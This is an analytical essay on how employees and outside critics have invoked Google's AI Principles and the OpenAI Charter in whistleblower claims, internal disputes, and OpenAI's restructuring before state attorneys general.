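Google would have more trouble arguing that its principles were puffery. "Be socially beneficial" is puffery by almost any standard, but a promise not to build weapons is a specific commitment, and Sundar Pichai had introduced the AI Principles as "concrete standards". The documents might justify questions from the SEC about how Google enforced its policy, even if they fall well short of proving fraud. The SEC declined to comment to The Washington Post. It doesn't publish complaints and doesn't have to investigate them, and no action on this one had become public by early December 2026.

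An employee can also claim that investors were misled without having to prove fraud. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report, to a manager or others covered by the law, what they reasonably believe is a legal violation. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, relied on this section after the company fired him in March 2022. He had challenged a Google paper that called an AI method for laying out computer chips "superhuman".

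In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), Chatterjee says he believed the paper could deceive a company discussing a $120 million cloud deal and could inflate Alphabet's share price. He adds that it broke promises to shareholders in the AI Principles, where Google pledged to "uphold high standards of scientific excellence", and in the code of conduct, which Alphabet published on its investor relations site. A court might well consider both promises puffery. But Chatterjee needed only a reasonable belief that Google was breaking the law, and the published promises help explain why someone without legal training might have believed this. The cloud deal was still his strongest ground, and it would have been just as suspect without any AI Principles.

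Google has stood by the research. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to throw out Chatterjee's claims, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). This let him try to prove them, but the judge did not decide whether the paper was misleading or why Google fired him.

### United Kingdom

British employees can bring a claim based on their own beliefs instead of their employer's promises. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate over religious or philosophical belief. Since *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), tribunals have asked whether a belief is genuine, serious, coherent, about a weighty aspect of human life, worthy of respect in a democratic society and more than an opinion about present facts.

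In May, Booth (2026) reported in *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested* that an AI engineer at Google DeepMind in London is using this law. The engineer had handed out flyers in the office accusing Google of supplying military AI to forces committing genocide. He had also emailed colleagues about Google's removal of the Exclusions in 2025 and urged them to join a union. He says Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should have any part in war crimes. He also argues that his emails and flyers made him a whistleblower.

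A belief stated that generally has a good chance of qualifying for protection. Tribunals have protected much more divisive ones. Prinsley (2026), in *Ruling that David Miller was wrongfully dismissed by University of Bristol*, reported in August that an appeal tribunal had upheld a ruling in favour of an academic whose university dismissed him over anti-Zionist beliefs. But the engineer would also have to show that Google treated him as it did because of his belief. The Court of Appeal held in *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025) that an employer may act against an objectionable way of expressing a belief if its response is proportionate, so Google could argue that it was responding to the flyers rather than the belief.

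His whistleblowing claim depends on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects disclosures that a worker reasonably believes are in the public interest and tend to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. Withdrawing a voluntary promise is none of these. Helping with war crimes would be, but he would need to have disclosed information about it, not just made an accusation. The Act also limits who may receive a protected disclosure, and telling colleagues is not the same as telling the employer.

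He says Google laid him off in September 2025, but Google concluded after meetings with his manager that he had resigned. Google DeepMind said his account "does not accurately reflect the facts", and Booth understood its position to be that it would not fire someone for expressing opinions in line with company policy. No ruling on the claim had become public by early December 2026.

Contracts can also restrict what dissenters say after they leave. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Google employees had signed a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work, criticised the company publicly anyway. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving.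 British law already voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure, but Google's promise has some practical value because much criticism of a contract such as Nimbus would not qualify for that protection.

### Laws that make a company follow its published policy

California has made one kind of published policy enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework or a materially misleading statement about its compliance. A company may change its framework but must publish any material change and the reasons within 30 days.

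The law also protects certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. This protection covers such an employee who reasonably believes that the company has ignored the framework it wrote. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

These protections would have helped few of the dissenters at Google. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally exclude an engineer who works on search or cloud contracts. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. The definition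 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which rules out most complaints about Pentagon contracts. A motto or a list of ethical principles does not become a framework just by appearing on the same website as one.

Employees outside that group can still use California's general whistleblower law if they can point to a breach of another statute or regulation. In June 2026 a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in a California court, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he had warned repeatedly about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in Grok, the company's chatbot. Discriminatory bias can break existing law regardless of a company's stated values, so a warning about it may have a firmer legal basis than a complaint that relies on those values alone.

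## The OpenAI Charter in disputes inside the company

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months before Google published its AI Principles. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) found that the Charter's wording had not changed since at least March 2019. The Charter makes broader promises than any Google's staff could cite, but OpenAI staff have hardly ever quoted it in the company's main internal disputes since its publication. They have more often appealed to the company's mission, a single sentence that opens the Charter and also appears in OpenAI's legal documents and public statements.

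### The four parts of the Charter

The OpenAI Charter defines the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself but will "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to do so. On paper, then, OpenAI could succeed without building AGI itself. The Charter groups its principles under four headings, and each contains something that either side of a dispute could cite.

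| Part of the Charter | What dissenters can quote | What management can quote |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | The duty to humanity, and a promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" |
| Long-term safety | A commitment to safety research, and the stop-and-assist clause | OpenAI will work out the details "in case-by-case agreements" |
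| Technical leadership | OpenAI will try to lead in areas "directly aligned with our mission" | OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" |
| Cooperative orientation | A promise to cooperate actively with other institutions | OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing |

The Charter's promise to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power covers "AI or AGI", so it applies to the models OpenAI already sells. But people can disagree about when power is "unduly" concentrated. OpenAI also promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, which is a weaker commitment than avoiding them.

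The stop-and-assist clause is the most specific promise in the Charter. OpenAI explains that it fears a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". To invoke the clause, an employee would have to persuade the company that another project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and is close to building AGI first. The Charter's definition of AGI also makes it hard to establish when AGI has arrived. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Willison recounts that the two companies reportedly agreed to test this by whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In 2025 they agreed to have a panel of independent experts verify AGI, but an employee invoking the Charter has no such panel or profit threshold to appeal to.

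The Charter passage most useful to management is in the section on technical leadership, which says OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". An employee who wants to delay a model for more testing has to address that sentence. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quoted the part about the cutting edge to California's attorney general in defense of a planned restructuring. OpenAI argued that it could not stay on the cutting edge with donations alone, since GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. Opponents of the restructuring, including former staff, had quoted the same sentence a month earlier in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), but they treated building AGI as a means to the mission and held that the mission must take priority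 when the two conflict.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, took a similar view when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. Asked about the need for massive computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported. Her view of the mission is defensible but hard to reconcile with the Charter's aim of staying at the cutting edge, which a laboratory can hardly do without a great deal of computing power. In the Charter, OpenAI put humanity's interests above those of its stakeholders, but it put caution above speed only in the stop-and-assist clause.

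The Charter's section on cooperation has attracted the least attention, even where it would have strengthened an argument. In October 2026 three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, defended close work with outside safety organisations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They appealed to OpenAI's mission but did not cite the Charter.

### How OpenAI used the Charter with its own staff

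OpenAI's leaders told staff and the public that the Charter bound the company. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman saying in 2018 that OpenAI had made the Charter public "so the public would hold us accountable". When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year, it wrote that the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims (OpenAI, 2019). Every employee and investor signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and the paperwork began with a warning in a large purple box. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the for-profit's operating agreement, which also placed the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit.

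These agreements gave the Charter a stronger legal basis than Google's AI Principles had, but they mainly required employees to accept that the Charter might cost them money.

OpenAI also used the Charter to assess its staff. The Next Web (2020), summarising an investigation by the journalist Karen Hao, reported that the company tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter, and that Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture". As with Google's code of conduct, management could therefore mark employees down for falling short of the Charter, but employees had no formal way to do the same to management.

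In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. They claimed that OpenAI had used its nonprofit control to attract people who worried about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Some reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted that control. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that the Charter was "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

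OpenAI did not comment directly on Markov's allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that it planned to adopt the same corporate form as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. Markov was one of those at Anthropic, so a competitor paid his salary, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that a win for Musk could cost him a lot of money. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy, and engineers who joined to build products may have cared much less about the Charter. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* notes that the judge rejected the brief because it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal questions before her. Campbell, another of the twelve, did later tell the jury that the mission had drawn her to the company.

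If the former staff are right, the Charter attracted people who would later object, as "Don't be evil" may have done at Google.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman. Its announcement said that he had not been consistently candid with the board, and that the board's responsibility was to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. Unlike dissenting employees, the board had the formal power to remove him, but its case against him was mostly about honesty. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire him, testified in 2026 that the board was concerned about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. None of this breached a particular clause of the Charter, although a board that can't trust its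 chief executive would struggle to enforce the Charter at all.

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The employees who signed the letter demanding the board's resignation repeatedly appealed to OpenAI's mission but never mentioned the Charter. They wrote that the board's resignation would "best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public" (InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent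 with the mission" (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*).

The signatories treated that remark as proof that the directors were unfit, but the Charter gives it some support. If OpenAI's duty is to humanity and it can fulfil its mission by helping others, the company itself does not have to survive. But closing OpenAI would have helped humanity only if its people and technology ended up somewhere safer, and the staff were threatening to take their skills to Microsoft, which had no such charter. The signatories could also have quoted the Charter's sentence about staying at the cutting edge, which OpenAI could not do with 23 employees.

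People signed for different reasons. Campbell told the jury in 2026 that she had supported Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, agreed that the board should resign but objected to details of the letter, and he recalled pressure to sign, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*. Critics of the later restructuring attributed the letter to employees' financial stake in OpenAI's profits. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". Nobody can determine why each of the 747 people signed, and an employee could believe in the mission and also want to protect valuable shares.

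In another letter to the board, dated 21 November, people describing themselves as former employees expressed concern about allegations of misconduct against Altman. An online user called Yσɠƚԋσʂ reposted the letter, and its authorship is uncertain. If the writers were former employees, they could not threaten to resign.

The 747 signatories won most of what they asked for. According to OpenAI (2023), Altman returned within days, two independent directors resigned, and the new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Over the following months OpenAI added five independent directors, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline. Appealing to the mission let the signatories present their demand as more than loyalty to a popular boss. But the board gave way to a credible threat that almost everyone would resign, with jobs waiting at Microsoft,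 and the same letter with only 50 signatures would probably have changed nothing.

The outcome also made the Charter less useful to later dissenters. The directors had the authority to enforce it, but they had just lost to the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. Campbell said she was concerned that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### The resignations and the "right to warn" letter of 2024

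In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Sutskever did not criticise the company in his farewell. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and repeated the mission's phrase about AGI benefiting all of humanity, but he didn't cite the Charter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left that year, wrote that he quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This was a judgement about the company's future conduct, and he made it without quoting the mission or the Charter.

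Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he believed that this would cost him his shares. OpenAI told departing staff in a standard letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep shares they had already earned. The release banned them from ever criticising the company. After Vox revealed the practice, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the failure to catch it sooner was "on me". Vox then obtained company documents that both men had signed, which raised doubts about their accounts. Markov concluded that Altman had lied, although Altman may have signed without reading every clause. Markov also came to doubt that OpenAI meant what it had promised in the Charter.

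OpenAI's restrictions on leavers led to a broader campaign. On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of those, including all four current OpenAI employees, stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money people had earned
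- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed

The signatories cited neither the Charter nor OpenAI's mission. They argued that staff needed to be able to speak about serious risks, including human extinction, because AI companies had themselves acknowledged them. That argument applies to any company that has acknowledged such risks, whereas the Charter applies only to OpenAI, and two of the signatories had come from Google DeepMind. They also wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to put the Charter first, was the best-known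 structure of that kind, so people who thought the board had failed had little reason to base their argument on the Charter.

The signatories mainly wanted a recognized right to raise concerns through a formal process. Management could reasonably worry that staff would disclose confidential research whenever they disagreed with a safety decision. The signatories partly addressed this worry by accepting that employees should first raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, if an adequate process for doing so existed.

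Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* noted that OpenAI said it had already reversed its policy on exit agreements. The leaked documents and the resulting embarrassment explain the reversal better than the letter, which came later. OpenAI had also announced a Safety and Security Committee the week before the letter, but VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that many of its members were already on the board. This made it a weak answer to people who wanted someone independent to hear their concerns.

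The resignations did not protect OpenAI's safety teams either. By the end of 2024 the company had decided to dissolve both the Superalignment team and Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI, and offered members the chance to find other jobs there. Campbell left. She testified that it "would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work", again appealing to the mission. The Charter would have given her a stronger argument, because it committed OpenAI to "doing the research required to make AGI safe". Even so, management could have answered that other teams were doing that research.

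### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In early 2026 the US Defense Department was negotiating with Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic wanted to forbid its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that choose targets without direct human oversight. The talks collapsed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. That afternoon, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might reach its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the company did so within hours. The deal extended an earlier $200 million contract to classified work.

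Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, according to Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, which cited The Atlantic. Google staff also signed, and the total eventually approached 900. The signatories urged both companies to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, which suggests they drafted the letter before OpenAI signed its agreement. They warned that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Neither Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* nor HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes any appeal to the Charter or the mission.

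The Charter would have suited this dispute fairly well. A government that can watch all its citizens has more power over them, and OpenAI had promised not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But Google's employees could not hold their own management to OpenAI's Charter, and Anthropic's limits were more specific. Altman had also publicly endorsed those limits earlier that week, while already negotiating with the Pentagon. Critics who wanted to show he was inconsistent could cite that endorsement without arguing about what the 2018 Charter meant by "unduly".

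Altman, too, defended the agreement by citing OpenAI's values. He said that human responsibility for the use of force and bans on domestic mass surveillance were two of the company's "most important safety principles", and that "we put them into our agreement" (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*). According to Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026), OpenAI maintained that it had used a different route to secure the same restrictions Anthropic wanted. If that was true, dissenters and management shared these principles and disagreed only about whether the contract protected them.

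Altman also argued that OpenAI had been trying to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. According to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*, he told staff that Musk's xAI would probably promise the military "We'll do whatever you want". Refusing the work might therefore pass it to a less careful supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that he also thought it "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. CNN found that some employees were annoyed with Anthropic's admirers because Anthropic had itself worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny.

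Many others were unhappy with their own company. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". On 2 March Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He called the haste a mistake again at an all-hands meeting the next day. He apologised for how OpenAI had made the agreement but continued to defend the agreement itself. He also told staff that the company could not decide which military operations were good or bad.

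The dissenters got changes to the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that the new terms would forbid the Pentagon to use OpenAI's systems "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. They would also restrict the use of data bought from companies, such as phone location records, and would bar defence intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services without a separate change to the contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) quotes Altman saying the additions would "make our principles very clear". Staff were not the only source of pressure, since customers were also protesting and Anthropic's app reached the top of Apple's download chart for the first time.

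Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the new surveillance terms a significant improvement but said they did not address autonomous weapons. Other lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce the restrictions, and the word "intentionally" could allow surveillance that the Pentagon describes as accidental. Some OpenAI employees wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned colleagues, which would have let staff check management's account of the deal.

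## The OpenAI Charter before courts and attorneys general

Former OpenAI employees who believed the company was abandoning its Charter could take the matter to two state attorneys general. OpenAI began as a charity, and a state attorney general can go to court when a charity strays from its stated purpose. Google's dissenters had no such official, because Google is an ordinary business and its AI Principles were voluntary.

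In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that gave its former staff a reason to turn to courts and attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit arm since 2019. Under the plan, that arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

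### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company, but a charity has no shareholders, and the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit is all of humanity. States therefore leave enforcement of a charity's legal duties mainly to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general has authority over the nonprofit because it is incorporated there, and California's does because it holds its charitable assets there. Employees usually cannot bring such a case. In April 2025, the California attorney general's office refused to let Elon Musk sue on the state's behalf, although he had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars.

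The attorneys general can enforce the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not to advance anyone's private gain. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. A transaction that clearly threatens that purpose isn't binding, even if none of the people who approved it stood to profit.

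The attorneys general can't enforce the Charter in the same way, but it can help show what the certificate means. *Not for Private Gain* points out that courts in California and Delaware interpret a certificate much as they would a contract. A California judge will consider outside evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning it supports, while a Delaware judge will consider it only if the words are ambiguous. OpenAI's critics could therefore use the Charter more easily under California's rule. In its May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI declined to argue about which state's law applied.

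The for-profit arm's operating agreement had required it to put the Charter ahead of profit. The new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have no such duty unless OpenAI wrote one into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept a friend-of-the-court brief from twelve people who had worked at the company at various times between 2018 and 2024. They complained about how OpenAI had recruited them and argued that its restructuring would make it impossible to honour part of the Charter.

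Their example was the stop-and-assist clause. According to The Decoder, they wrote that under the plan OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to it. Ceasing to compete would mean giving up profits, so shareholders in control of OpenAI would want it to race ahead, "potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". A nonprofit board could accept the loss because it has no shareholders to satisfy.

They were probably right about the incentives, but they may have overestimated how credible the promise already was. In November 2023, the nonprofit board could not replace its chief executive once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Staff and investors would have had at least as much reason to resist a decision to stop competing.

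Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief because its factual assertions, mostly accounts of what managers had told the former employees, did not help her decide the motions before her. OpenAI and the other defendants had asked her to dismiss some of Musk's claims. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

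The judge had been more receptive to Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported Musk's request for a temporary order blocking the restructuring. A judge deciding on such an order has to consider the public interest, which was the subject of Encode's brief. The former employees had a similar concern, but they raised it at the wrong time and relied on facts that a court normally hears from witnesses. The judge's refusal therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had to follow its Charter.

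### "Not For Private Gain"

Six days after the brief, a larger group addressed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, who could enforce OpenAI's purpose. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, including five who had also joined the brief. The other signatories included Lessig and several other law professors, three Nobel laureates (Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz), and representatives of nonprofits, including Encode. No current OpenAI employee signed. Fortune reported that the group also sent the letter to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

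The signatories began by arguing that building AGI is only a means to OpenAI's purpose. They quoted the Charter and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

They then argued that the nonprofit could not protect this charitable purpose without controlling the company. PBC directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders could sue them for neglecting the public benefit. The attorneys general, who oversee charities, would lose most of their authority over the business if the nonprofit gave up control. The signatories concluded that giving it up would exceed the board's legal powers.

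They also did not think a high price would solve the problem, because money for health care and education, however useful, would not serve the specific purpose of making AGI safe and beneficial. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for nuclear safety selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

The signatories listed six safeguards they thought the plan put at risk. The last column below gives the outcome in October 2025, as the letter's organisers later assessed it.

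| Safeguard | Structure since 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | Partly, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
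| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No |
| The stop-and-assist clause applies | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but not in the PBC's certificate |

The stop-and-assist clause supported the signatories' view of OpenAI's purpose, because a company that existed to win a race would be unlikely to promise to drop out and help a rival. Anish Tondwalkar, an engineer who had left OpenAI the year before, called the clause an important assurance in a statement quoted in the Associated Press article *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. He warned that safeguards like it could "vanish overnight". Another signatory, Nisan Stiennon, said that OpenAI's duty to humanity "precludes giving up that control".

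The signatories also wanted the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether it thought no other leading AI company shared its mission. The question was awkward because the clause applies only to a project that shares OpenAI's values. If OpenAI said no competitor qualified, it would have to explain why, and if it named one, people could ask how close that company was to AGI.

The letter was weaker on competition. OpenAI had told the court that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff. The signatories replied that a competitive advantage did not justify the change, and that OpenAI's record did not show humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first. They cited rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on the safety of future AI. These criticisms are reasonable, but if nobody would fund OpenAI, the nonprofit's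 full control over it might matter little.

The signatories responded to the argument that America must stay ahead of China by saying that OpenAI could give its computing power and staff to another American company. This proposal is close to the spirit of the stop-and-assist clause, but it would have been a drastic step when no project had met the clause's conditions.

### OpenAI's answer in May 2025

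On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later its lawyers wrote to Bonta to defend the revised plan. They were answering a separate petition, sent on 9 April by a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, but many of the lawyers' arguments also applied to *Not for Private Gain*.

The lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. This was correct at the time, but the coalition had been criticising the plan OpenAI published in December, under which the public benefit corporation would have run the business.

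Their best argument was that OpenAI needed to change its structure to raise money. They said that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change soon. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion to AI. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI, which would also be bad for humanity.

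The lawyers denied that anyone had misused the charity's assets. Its main asset was a stake in the for-profit arm, received in 2019 in exchange for property that an independent valuer had priced. The lawyers argued that giving shares to employees served the mission because it attracted the people needed to build safe AGI. They also cited the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser, to show that a charity can properly control a business.

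OpenAI's lawyers quoted the former employees' brief to defend the structure OpenAI had adopted in 2019. In the brief, the twelve had called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" while defending the same structure against OpenAI's plan to replace it.

OpenAI also questioned its critics' motives, writing that many of its most powerful detractors "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". That is a fair point about Musk, who owns a competing AI company, but not about former employees who still held OpenAI shares, such as Todor Markov. OpenAI did not mention the stop-and-assist clause in the letter.

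*Not For Private Gain* (2025), a second letter to the attorneys general, objected to the May announcement, arguing that OpenAI was using "control" in a weaker sense than before. The nonprofit had managed the for-profit arm directly. Now it would choose the PBC's directors, who would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If the nonprofit fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same legal duties and might make the same decision. The letter added that nobody had enforced a PBC's public benefit in any reported Delaware case since the state created this type of company more than a decade earlier.

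They asked for the PBC's certificate to make the mission and the Charter the directors' primary duty. They also asked for the nonprofit to have enough power to enforce that duty, including the power to fire directors, or for an independent system of enforcement. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors "at any time, for any reason". The lawyers also confirmed that the directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, which was the organisers' main objection.

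### The 20 concessions

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general agreed not to object after obtaining concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 of them. The organisers judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

They thought the most important gains concerned safety. When PBC directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's leaders must meet the attorneys general's staff twice a year, and senior PBC executives must do so every quarter. OpenAI must also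 give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the nonprofit's rights.

These powers depend on people who have two jobs. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. A director who supports a product launch at the PBC might therefore have to consider blocking it on behalf of the nonprofit. The organisers doubted that even conscientious people could consistently keep the two roles apart. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

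The organisers considered the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI one of the worst results. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialise it, but that exclusion also ended. On matters other than safety and security, directors may again weigh profit against the mission. The organisers gave lobbying as an example of where the two might conflict.

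The financial result is harder to judge. The nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, compared with a stake of about $30 billion reported in January 2025. But it lost its claim to all profits above the investors' cap, and OpenAI has not published enough detail about the caps to show what that claim was worth. The nonprofit will also get more shares if the value of PBC shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The organisers worried that this would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.

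The PBC also had to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in Delaware's attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". The stop-and-assist clause therefore survived the restructuring, but the organisers noted that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate, which it isn't. The attorneys general could presumably object if OpenAI formally dropped the text, since it agreed with them to adopt the Charter. They would find it harder to act if OpenAI kept the Charter but decided that no other project ever met the clause's conditions. The organisers asked OpenAI to publish any information on how it would apply the clause.

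They also thought that adopting the Charter made it "unambiguous" that the mission was to ensure AGI is safe and beneficial, whoever builds it. This is a little optimistic, because the PBC adopted the whole Charter, including the sentence OpenAI had quoted to Bonta in May about being at the cutting edge.

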